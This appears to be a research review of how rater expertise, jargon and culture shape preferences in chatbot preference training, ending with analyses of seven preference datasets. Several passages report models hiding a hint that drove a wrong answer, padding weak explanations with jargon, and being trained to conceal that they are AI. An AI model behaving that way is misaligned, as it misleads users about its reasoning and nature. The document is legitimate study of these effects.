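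Some of this variation matters for preference training. The effect was larger when the same people rated material with and without neuroscience, which is similar to comparing two chatbot answers side by side. It was also larger when researchers asked participants how satisfied they were, or how well they felt they understood, than when they asked how convincing the material was or what verdict a juror should reach. The wording of a developer's instructions may therefore affect how much padding raters reward. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that neuroscience text improved 385 college students' ratings of good and circular explanations alike, and that adding brain images made no further difference, so a chatbot can produce the effect with plain text.

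Individual explanations can behave differently from the average. Väth and colleagues used the curse-of-knowledge item in a lecture course at the University of Göttingen from 2008 to 2022, collecting ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students. The remark about the frontal lobe lowered the good explanation's rating by about half a point on a scale from −2 to 2 and hardly changed the circular one's. In a later online study with all 18 findings, people with a comparable education again liked this item's good explanation best without the remark. Across the full set, differences between items were about as large as the difference between good and circular explanations. Researchers who tested only this item would have concluded that adding irrelevant neuroscience does not raise ratings.

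### Neuroscience, or any more basic science

Neuroscience might appeal to people because it is about the brain, or because it describes smaller parts and more basic processes than psychology does. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tried to test these possibilities separately. They ranked six fields from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. According to Ammerman, in *People Prefer Explanations That Refer to a More Fundamental Science*, they based the order partly on intuition and partly on which fields cite each other most. For each of 24 findings, they wrote good and bad explanations, with and without irrelevant information from the next field down. One finding was that male lizards bob their heads more when other males are near. The good explanation is that they are defending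 territory, and the version with irrelevant information adds that raised testosterone accompanies aggression. The four versions of an explanation never differed by more than four words, so length cannot account for the results.

Explanations that referred to a more basic science received an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those that did not. Ratings were higher with the added science in five of the six fields, although only the result for psychology was statistically significant on its own. Prestige alone does not explain this pattern. Explanations of neuroscience tended to be rated higher when they included biology, even though participants regarded biology less highly than neuroscience. In social science, adding psychology lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90, although participants regarded psychology more highly than social science.

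The participants were 147 workers from Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Anthropic found some of its early raters, and 112 psychology students at the University of Pennsylvania. Both groups rated good explanations about 1.76 on average, but the workers rated bad ones higher than the students did, at 0.76 compared with 0.24. Among the workers, the reference to a more basic science raised the average rating of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 and that of good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. The workers were also about twice the students' age, so education may not explain the difference between the groups.

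This broader version of the effect is now in some doubt. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce it in three preregistered online experiments. They used similar and sometimes identical materials, so different stimuli are unlikely to be the whole reason. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time.

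Better recent evidence on technical language in general comes from *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025), which reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed was only that crushing it can produce light. Another version added colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. Readers found the circular explanation more satisfying with the jargon, though no easier to understand. When an explanation already gave every step from cause to effect, adding jargon did not make it more satisfying, and replacing ordinary words with jargon made it less satisfying.

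Cruz and Lombrozo think this happens because lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the unfamiliar terms fill it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect as real ones, so readers cannot have been learning anything from the jargon. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but that isn't enough to explain the effect, because it did the same for complete explanations without making them more satisfying. The effect shrank when participants had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation, since either task exposed what was missing. A developer could build such a task into the rating process, but raters working quickly through pairs of answers are unlikely to do it unprompted.

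Padding an explanation with technical terms would therefore improve a rater pool's ratings mainly when the explanation is weak. A model trained on lay ratings could learn to add such terms when it has no real reason to offer, which is when they mislead most.

### Which raters reward the padding

Väth and colleagues' online study gives the most detailed picture of expertise. Its 430 participants ranged from people without a high-school diploma to lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. The less expert they were, the more the irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings. Based on the published coefficients, adding it multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 for people without a diploma, whereas replacing a circular explanation with a good one multiplied them by only 2. For the neuroscience academics, adding irrelevant neuroscience multiplied the odds by about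 0.6, so it lowered their ratings. The effect changed from positive to negative somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how two such pools might affect a model. If people chose between two explanations by the same judgements that produced their ratings, those without a diploma would prefer the padded version about 66% of the time and the academics about 41%. If a model started out equally likely to pad or not, and training were ideal with β = 0.25, it would pad 94% of the time after training on the first group and 20% after training on the second. None of these experiments trained a model, and real training would have a smaller effect. The estimate also relies on a statistical model that assumes the effect of padding changes evenly from one level of expertise to the next. There were only 37 people at the lowest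 level and 51 at the highest.

Väth and colleagues found no clear evidence that experts were better than others at telling good explanations from circular ones, and some experts gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy. These experts distinguished good explanations from bad ones much more sharply, rating them 1.53 and −0.66 on average. The studies used different explanations, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. But specialists whom a developer hires to get rid of padding may still accept some empty explanations.

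It is also unclear what kind of expertise matters. In the online study, the top two levels required work or a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field, while the lower ones were based on general education. A neuroscientist may recognize the frontal-lobe remark as irrelevant because they know about the frontal lobe, but might be as easily impressed as anyone by irrelevant chemistry.

Other traits have predicted less. Bennett and McLaughlin concluded that results differed between studies more because of the material and the questions than because of participants' characteristics, such as a belief that mind and body are separate. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report of the failed replications, found no difference between conservatives and liberals. This is weak evidence that politics is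 irrelevant, because the paper found no general effect of padding either.

### Explanations given by machines

People with technical training can also be swayed by padding, though of a different kind. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 American undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who had no background in programming or AI. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically and differed only in their explanations. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another announced each move without giving reasons, and the third displayed a list of unlabelled numbers.

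Overall, participants ranked the robot that gave reasons highest and the one with the numbers lowest. The odds of ranking the announcing robot higher were about twice as great for the workers as for the students, and the reverse was true for the numerical robot. The workers valued the announcements as confirmation that the robot was doing what it said. Many students believed that they could use the numbers to find faults, even when they had no idea what the numbers meant. The students rated the numerical robot as more intelligent than the announcing one, although they found it harder to understand. Some of the workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, but because they could not understand them at all.

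This study, unlike the neuroscience experiments, concerns a machine's explanations of its own behaviour. The numbers were the robot's actual estimates of each possible move's value, and it chose the move with the highest. The reasons came from a separate system designed to produce what a person might have said while making the same moves. Participants therefore preferred plausible explanations with no direct connection to the robot's decisions over those taken straight from the decision process. The students liked the numbers more than the other participants did, which happened to favour the more faithful display, but few of them could read the numbers, which had no labels and so were hardly an explanation.

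Comparisons involving language models come mostly from medicine, and their results are less clear-cut. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025) asked 189 bariatric patients in Germany to rate answers by GPT-4o and by human specialists. About 65% preferred the model's answers and 19% the specialists', and the preference for the model was stronger among patients with less education. But the model's answers were more than twice as long, so patients may have preferred them for their length. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication. Evaluators at all three levels preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, but the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33%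 and the expert in 56%. Raters can agree almost perfectly about which answer is better while disagreeing about the errors in the worse one, and ordinary preference data records only which answer they chose.

Knowledge of the exact topic may matter more than expertise in the broad field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment in which experts reviewed cases where they and an AI judge had disagreed about a research report. They could keep their own judgement, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. Experts whose knowledge matched the question less closely deferred to the model more often. Deferring is reasonable when the model is right, but a pool of near-experts who see an AI judge's reasons may pass on some of the judge's preferences as their own.

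Even a specialist in the right field has little evidence for judging whether an explanation is faithful. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate answers by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians judged matters such as accuracy, logical consistency and possible harm, while the lay participants judged whether the answers were trustworthy, usable and easy to understand. Because the two groups answered different questions, it is impossible to tell from their scores whether they would have chosen different answers.

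In a separate test on 100 medical exam questions, the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The paper treats the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but they are closer to measures of correctness. Such ratings could not reveal the influence of a hint the model didn't mention.

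## How judgements of explanations differ between cultures

Rater pools differ in nationality as well as expertise, and psychologists have long compared how people from different countries explain events, mostly East Asians and North Americans. Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and systems of thought*, argue that East Asians tend to think holistically, attending to the whole situation, looking for causes in it and trying to reconcile opposing views. Westerners, on this theory, think more analytically. They focus on a single person or object, categorise it and apply rules to it, including those of formal logic. If these tendencies carry over to how raters judge explanations, a model trained on a Chinese pool's ratings would mention circumstances and seek compromises more often than one trained on an American pool's.

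In some of the experiments behind the theory, people wrote explanations themselves. In others they said how far they accepted a cause or a statement, and in a few they said which of two arguments they preferred. Preference training uses only preferences, and someone may well prefer an explanation they would never have written.

### Character and circumstances

*Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) compared English-language and Chinese-language newspaper reports of the same crimes. The English-language reports put more weight on the criminals' dispositions, and the Chinese-language reports put more on their situations. This is evidence about the explanations people produce, and a reporter's choice of causes also depends on sources and editors. Other results in the paper concern the causes people accept. American and Chinese students perceived different causes in social events but not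 in physical ones, and Chinese survey respondents gave different weights to personal and situational causes.

*Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues, 2002) summarizes a 1999 review of more research of this kind by Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan. According to the summary, East Asians see behaviour as the joint result of a person and a situation, whereas Americans tend to see it as an expression of character. East Asians are therefore less prone to the "fundamental attribution error", which is to blame or credit someone's character for behaviour that the situation plainly forced. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a paper published by the US National Academies, made the stronger claim that the error "fails to occur" in India, China and Japan.

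Miyamoto and Kitayama (2002) measured the error by giving 58 American and 49 Japanese undergraduates an essay for or against the death penalty and telling them that the writer had been assigned a side. The students then estimated the writer's real opinion on a 15-point scale. The Americans' estimates for the two essays differed by 7.5 points and the Japanese students' by only 2.3, which suggests that the Japanese students made more allowance for the assignment.

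A much larger study did not reproduce this difference. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments, including this one, with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. It compared samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies with less WEIRD samples. The gap between the two essays' writers was 1.81 standard deviations in the WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the less WEIRD ones, whereas the original study had found 2.47 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Japanese. The less WEIRD samples came from many places besides East Asia, so a difference specific to Japan could have gone unnoticed. But the claim that people outside the West hardly make this error looks wrong.

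Very few of these studies asked which explanation people preferred. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) lists one that did, in which Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations and Americans preferred simpler ones. Such a difference would directly affect preference training, since raters who want detail would reward longer answers.

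### Compromise and contradiction

Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, studied "dialectical" thinking, by which they mean accepting that both sides of an apparent contradiction may hold some truth. They asked 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students in the natural sciences at the University of Michigan to write about two everyday conflicts, so here too the students were producing explanations rather than judging them. For a conflict between mothers and daughters over values, 72% of the Chinese responses found causes on both sides and sought a compromise, compared with 26% of the American responses. For a conflict between having fun and going to school, the figures were about half and 12%, respectively.

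The same students then took the only test in this group that resembles a rater's task. In each of two pairs, they read two arguments for the same conclusion and said which was more persuasive and which they liked more. One pair argued against Aristotle's belief that heavier objects fall faster. The logical argument, from Galileo, was that if Aristotle were right, a heavy object on top of a light one would have to fall faster than the heavy one alone, because the two weigh more together, but also slower, because the light one acts as a brake. The dialectical argument was that Aristotle was wrong because he considered objects apart from their surroundings, such as wind and height. The other pair argued for the existence of God, one from the need for a first cause and the other from the need for a viewpoint above all individual ones.

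Each student made four choices. The Chinese students picked the dialectical argument 2.22 times on average, or 55.5% of the time, and the Americans 1.56 times, or 39%. Peng and Nisbett conclude that the Chinese preferred dialectical arguments, but in a group of 32 people 55.5% is only about 1.2 standard errors above an even split. The evidence that the Americans preferred logical arguments is stronger. If both percentages are taken at face value, a model that began with both styles equally likely would argue dialectically 71% of the time after ideal training at β = 0.25 on the Chinese students' choices, and 14% of the time after the same training on the Americans'.

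These results call for caution because each style appeared in only two arguments, and the arguments differed in quality as well as style. Galileo's is a real refutation and the remark about wind is not, so the results may reflect these four texts more than logical and dialectical explanations in general.

In their last experiment, Peng and Nisbett measured how strongly 136 students at Beijing University and 102 at Michigan believed brief reports of research, such as a finding that smokers tend to be thin. Some students read only one side of each question, and others read two reports that seemed to conflict. Americans who read both reports believed the more plausible one even more firmly than those who read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the plausible report less and the implausible one more. Peng and Nisbett point out that both reactions are mistakes, because evidence against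 a claim should not strengthen belief in it. A chatbot that sets out both sides of a question might therefore leave its Chinese and American readers with different beliefs, but the experiment did not test which kind of answer they would prefer to read.

Later attempts to find these differences have had mixed results. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of the decade after Peng and Nisbett's paper, found that many studies had replicated and extended their main finding. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015), Mercier, Zhang and colleagues reran two of the original experiments and added a new one, and their Chinese and French participants behaved much alike. *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context* compared how Japanese and French participants responded when another person contradicted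 their opinions, and both groups favoured their own position to the same degree. These failures don't refute the original result, since French people may not reason like Americans, but they make it unsafe to assume that Asian raters will reward compromise and Western raters will reward taking sides.

### Logic and intuition

Norenzayan and colleagues ran four studies in which logic and intuition favoured different answers. In the one closest to a rating task, 92 European American, 74 Asian American and 93 Korean students scored 20 arguments from 0 to 10 for how convincing they were. One argument was that all birds have ulnar arteries, and therefore all eagles do. Another, equally valid, drew the same conclusion about penguins, which are less typical birds. Over the first ten arguments, when each student had seen only typical cases or only untypical ones, the Koreans found the typical cases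 more convincing and the European Americans scored both alike. The students then switched to the other kind for the last ten, and all the groups favoured typical cases to about the same extent.

A rater reads many varied answers in a row and so is more like a student in the second half of the experiment, which means the cultural difference might be weaker in rating work. But when the researchers compared each student's scores across both halves, typicality still influenced the Koreans more than the European Americans.

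In another of the four studies, 87 European Americans and 99 Koreans judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises. Both groups were more willing to accept a valid argument if its conclusion was believable, and this bias was stronger among the Koreans. The groups did not differ in this way on invalid arguments. The Koreans also said "yes, it follows" less often to every kind of argument, including abstract ones with letters in place of words, on which the two groups were equally accurate. This general reluctance to say yes may account for part of the difference in bias. If nearly everyone accepts valid arguments with believable conclusions, the reluctance will mainly lower acceptance of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

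Norenzayan and colleagues also showed 157 students two groups of drawings, such as flowers, and asked them to place a new drawing with one of the groups. The new drawing shared one defining feature, such as a long stem, with every member of one group but looked more like the other group overall. When asked which group the drawing belonged to, European Americans, Asian Americans and East Asians all tended to go by the single feature. When asked which group it was most similar to, European Americans still did so 69% of the time, but East Asians did so only 41% of the time. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the wording affected Westerners too. In their WEIRD samples it had a large effect, typically 0.95 standard deviations, whereas the original study had found none among European Americans.

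One related difference has held up better. *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples* (2023) reports a replication, with 3,535 participants, of an earlier finding that Chinese people are more likely than Westerners to group things by how they relate rather than by category. This gives the general theory some support, though grouping objects is very different from judging an explanation.

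### Countries and the people in them

Even a real difference between national averages may predict individual raters' judgements poorly. In Peng and Nisbett's preference test, Chinese students' average liking for dialectical arguments was about 0.6 standard deviations higher than Americans'. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would still like these arguments more than a randomly chosen Chinese student about a third of the time. In the three studies by Norenzayan and colleagues that included Asian Americans, this group reasoned like European Americans or fell between them and East Asians, so a pool recruited by ethnicity within the United States would not be a substitute for a pool in Korea.

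Averages also change. In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine attribution and dialectical thinking, which Morris, Peng and Nisbett studied in the 1990s. If young Chinese people now combine both outlooks, as Wang and colleagues argue, the earlier results may not describe the generation that does most rating work.

Raters are probably untypical of their countries. The InstructGPT respondents, for example, were mostly young graduates. None reported being Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and the largest groups, Filipinos and Bangladeshis, have received little attention in this research. Peters and Carman do cite older findings that Filipinos, among others, agree more than Westerners that roles and duties describe a person better than traits do, and that Indians explain behaviour more by its context than Americans do. These experiments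 do not show whether a Filipino contractor paid to compare chatbot answers rewards such explanations.

### Explanations of AI systems

The explanations people want from a machine may differ from those they would give for a neighbour's behaviour. Peters and Carman looked for evidence in explainable AI, a field that builds tools to show users why a system produced its output. In July 2022, they searched three databases and found 206 studies that had asked people about such explanations. They each coded every study independently, recording where the participants came from, what kind of explanation they saw, whether the researchers recognized that culture might affect the results, and how widely the researchers generalized those results.

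Of the 206 studies Peters and Carman examined, 99 (48%) did not give the participants' country or region. Of the other 107, 87 had only WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) participants, nine had only non-WEIRD ones and 11 had both. Fifty-three studies included participants from the United States, five from China and four from India. In 193 of the 206 (94%), Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences in how people respond to explanations. Researchers nevertheless drew conclusions about users or people in general in 63 of the 87 studies with only WEIRD participants. Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews, and only two mentioned cultural differences in the explanations people want, without going into detail.

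Peters and Carman argue that the usual AI explanations are better suited to individualist cultures, where people see the self as separate from others, than to collectivist ones, where people see it as connected to others. In 183 of the studies they reviewed, the explanations cited something inside the system, such as its confidence or the features it had weighed. These explanations often used mental terms, and Peters and Carman liken them to explaining a person's action by beliefs and desires. For example, a learning platform called Wiski told students that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. Peters and Carman suggest that people in collectivist cultures might prefer to hear that the exercise had suited most other users at that level. Only seven studies considered explanations based on things like social rules, context or function, and none compared how people reacted to the two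 kinds of explanation.

The argument depends on two assumptions that nobody appears to have tested. One is that people want machines to explain themselves the way they would explain a person's behaviour. The other is that people who cite circumstances in their own explanations also prefer explanations from others that do so. Peters and Carman say they had no data on whether the two kinds of culture respond differently to AI explanations. They also covered only papers in English, and their search ended four months before ChatGPT appeared, so most of the explanations in those papers were scores, charts or short fixed sentences rather than a chatbot's prose.

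A preference for situational reasons could affect how faithful explanations are, as well as their style. The real cause of a chatbot's answer is sometimes external, such as a professor's opinion in the prompt. Raters who see circumstances as a normal kind of reason might be less likely to mark down a model for admitting this. That is a guess, but an experiment could test it by showing raters in several countries the same pairs of explanations, one with the admission and one without. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared AI explanations this way, although some datasets of chatbot preferences record where the raters live.

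### A Chinese and an American developer's models

In the closest recent work, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the psychologists' tests to models instead of people. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and used the companies' image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, for drawing tasks. They prompted each model 100 times in English and 100 in Chinese on each of eight tasks, four of which concerned holistic and analytic thinking.

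In one task the model read about an employee who kept arriving late and rated ten possible reasons, some to do with the individual and some with the group or situation. In another it chose which two of three things go together, for example a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because they are related, and Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. In the remaining tasks the model described a picture and drew a landscape. East Asians tend to mention or draw more objects and to place the horizon higher. The table gives the average scores, combining the two languages in the model columns and the two developers' models in the language columns.

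| Measure | Human pattern | Chinese models | US models | Prompts in Chinese | Prompts in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual causes | Higher in North America | 4.75 | 4.67 | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| Collective causes | Higher in East Asia | 3.17 | 2.81 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Pairing by relationship | Higher in East Asia | 6.04 | 8.10 | 7.10 | 7.04 |
| Objects described | Higher in East Asia | 12.3 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
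| Objects drawn | Higher in East Asia | 8.1 | 11.5 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| Height of horizon | Higher in East Asia | 520 | 533 | 523 | 530 |

The models did not consistently follow the pattern of their developers' countries. Only two of the six measures, collective causes and objects described, matched what the human studies would predict. ERNIE gave more weight than GPT-4o to collective causes, but also slightly more to individual ones. On pairing, GPT-4o, the American model, answered much more like East Asians than ERNIE did.

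Prompting in Chinese had the expected effect on both kinds of cause and on the number of objects drawn, but the effects on causes were small and came mainly from ERNIE. For pairing, the two models' scores changed greatly in opposite directions, which the average does not show. Hu and colleagues report that ERNIE's score fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese. Given the averages in the table, GPT-4o's must have risen from about 7.3 to 8.9. Switching to Chinese therefore moved the American model towards the East Asian pattern and the Chinese model away from it.

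These results are less solid than 400 observations per task might suggest. Running one prompt a hundred times shows how a model responds to that prompt, and a story about a different employee could give another result. Both language models are also old now. The study does establish that a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of how it will handle causes and categories.

Hu and colleagues partly attribute the masking of cultural differences to preference training. Their best example is a task in which the model imagined being a person and rated how often it would ideally feel various emotions. Prompted in English, ERNIE gave calm, pleasant feelings the highest possible rating every time. They attribute this to training that rewards an assistant for always being positive. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test versions of either model from before preference training, so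 the uniformity could have come from an earlier stage.

More basically, the comparison can't isolate the effect of raters. As with OpenAI's and Anthropic's early models, the two models differ in too many other ways, including the mix of Chinese and English text they learned from. The paper also doesn't identify the raters behind either model. If ERNIE had matched the Chinese pattern on every test, Chinese text could have been the cause. It didn't, but its raters may still have had an effect that something else in its training cancelled out.

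The tasks also didn't require models to explain their own answers. A model that rates ten reasons for an employee's lateness is judging possible causes of someone else's behaviour, so the scores don't measure faithfulness. Researchers have come closer to isolating the influence of raters in experiments with people from the United States and Britain.

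## What the raters behind seven preference datasets rewarded

The choices people make when rating chatbots are more direct evidence about preference training than psychology experiments are. Researchers have published several large collections of these choices, but most do not record who made each one. PRISM and Community Alignment do, so researchers can compare groups of raters.

### Two datasets that record who the raters were

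For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant filled in a survey, then held about six conversations with chatbots, some on any subject and others on their values or on a topic that divides their community. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would not sway the scores, but this also left little room for explanations.

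Although the sample covers many countries, it leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English. The models' rankings shifted with region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. But random groups of 100 participants also disagreed widely about the top ten models, so some of the regional shifts may be noise.

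Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they valued qualities such as factuality and fluency in a chatbot. These answers correlated only weakly with how important participants later rated the same qualities when explaining their choices. Asking raters which explanations they like may therefore be a poor substitute for recording which ones they pick.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe Community Alignment, a larger dataset they built at Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two-thirds of them are in languages other than English. Raters chose the best of four answers, sometimes to their own prompts and sometimes to prompts the researchers had written. The median rater completed 26 conversations, which is often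 enough to estimate one person's tastes, compared with six in PRISM. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choices in writing.

### How to find out what raters reward

A reward model trained on preference data can predict raters' choices, but it does not show what they liked. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for describing raters' preferences in words and applied it to seven datasets. Two were PRISM and Community Alignment. A third was Anthropic's early preference data, for which 28 of the 115 raters made most of the choices. The other four were votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website whose rankings developers compete to top; Reddit comments, rated by upvotes; PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety; and Tulu 3, a mixture of data for training open models.

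The method first looks for ways that paired answers differ. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. Each feature therefore tends to capture one recurring difference, such as one answer using emojis when the other does not.

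The researchers then use GPT-5 to put each feature into words. It reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with the feature's measured values.

Finally, a regression relates each feature to the raters' choices:

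P(A preferred to B) = σ(k + bz + cℓ)

Here z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in their word counts, and σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. The regression finds the values of k, b and c that best fit the choices. It includes ℓ to control for length, because raters often favour longer answers and an answer with headings and lists may be longer.

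Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, which is the predicted win rate of the answer with more of a feature minus that of the answer with less. If two answers are equally long, a gain of 19 points means the one with more of the feature is predicted to win about 59.5% of the time and the other 40.5%.

On average, these features achieve about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting raters' choices. The share is 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for Anthropic's data, so the features miss much of what Anthropic's raters rewarded. The features also fit the reasons Community Alignment raters gave. In a sample of 5,000 choices, 60% of the written reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

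Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Their results therefore concern advice, opinion and conversation, and may not apply to how a model explains a calculation.

### Format and certainty

The table shows the results most relevant to explanation style. The last column shows the share of answer pairs in which the feature was active.

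| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses disclaimers, hypotheticals and other cautious framing | −21 | 22% |
| Anthropic's data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
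| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 | 12% |

Raters in several datasets preferred visible structure to plain paragraphs, most strongly in Community Alignment. There, a prose answer would beat an equally long one with lists only about 26% of the time. One rater who chose a list of stops for a bike tour said the format made the route easier to follow. The evidence from PRISM is mixed, perhaps because a 50-word answer hardly needs headings. Kirk and colleagues found that numbered points raised an answer's score and line breaks lowered it. These and a few other surface features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

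The datasets differed more on certainty. Definitive answers did better than vaguer ones on Reddit, but definitive opinions did worse in PRISM. A gain of 8 points corresponds to a win rate of 54%, and a loss of 8 points to one of 46%. Other things being equal, ideal training at β = 0.1 would produce a model that gave the definitive answer 83% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second.

PRISM's participants rewarded substantive answers in a neutral tone. They marked down answers that expressed uncertainty instead of giving information, and refusing to take any position on a controversial topic lowered an answer's score by 14 points.

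The result for Anthropic's data needs similar care because the feature combines uncertainty with deflection. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the closest match was an answer that dodges the question by expressing confusion or a lack of knowledge. A rater who rejects such an answer might still welcome an explanation that gives a reason and says it is only probably right. The ratings don't show whether the rater objected to the uncertainty or the deflection, so a model trained on them may learn to avoid uncertainty altogether. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on Anthropic's data made models more overconfident.

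None of the features measures faithfulness, but a few concern whether a model describes itself accurately. In PRISM, answers that did not mention being an AI gained 8 points. Kirk and colleagues also found that phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered scores, though less than refusals did. Participants may only have found these phrases tedious, since they often come before a refusal. Still, training on their scores would discourage a model from disclosing that it is an AI, a basic and usually relevant fact about itself.

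On Reddit, comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance gained 10 points. The commenters' anecdotes may well be true, but a language model that learned the same habit would have to invent the experience behind its advice. The Reddit evidence is mixed, because general advice without personal anecdotes also gained 7 points over its alternatives.

### Why the datasets cannot isolate the raters

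These contrasts may reflect the different questions in the two datasets rather than a preference for confidence among Reddit users and for balance among PRISM's international participants. Many of the Reddit comments answered requests for advice, whereas PRISM's participants often raised subjects such as abortion, religion and war. Someone who rewards a definitive answer about which drill to buy could still penalize a definitive opinion about abortion.

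The method learns a separate set of features for each dataset, so the features also differ in meaning. To correct for this, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini look for the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. Preferences still conflicted. Raters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in Anthropic's data. Differing feature definitions can't explain these conflicts, though the questions, instructions and available answers still varied between datasets.

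What raters reward can depend heavily on the answers they are shown, even when the instructions match. Community Alignment and PRISM used the same words to ask raters to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its answers independently from many models, and they differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for answers that reflected diverse values, and these differed mainly in content.

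In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, a result that is easy to misread as a lack of concern for the environment. Of the raters, 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the answers suggest that they were rejecting irrelevant advice. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for example, one answer recommended renting or buying second-hand because sustainability should come first. The request for diverse values had produced this off-topic answer, and the rater chose one about clothes instead.

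The same caution applies to the kinds of cause an explanation cites. Community Alignment raters favoured practical suggestions over answers that turned the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique by 36 points. They may dislike explanations in terms of social systems, or they may only dislike getting one when they have asked for help with a website. A reward model trained on their choices can't reliably distinguish these two preferences, and might score answers that cite social causes lower even when the question is about society.

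### Comparing raters within Community Alignment

Comparing groups of raters within one dataset avoids many of these problems. Community Alignment's raters all followed the same procedure and judged answers from the same model. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fitted one regression that gave all raters the same preference and another that let the preference differ between groups. They then tested whether the second fitted significantly better, after correcting for the number of features.

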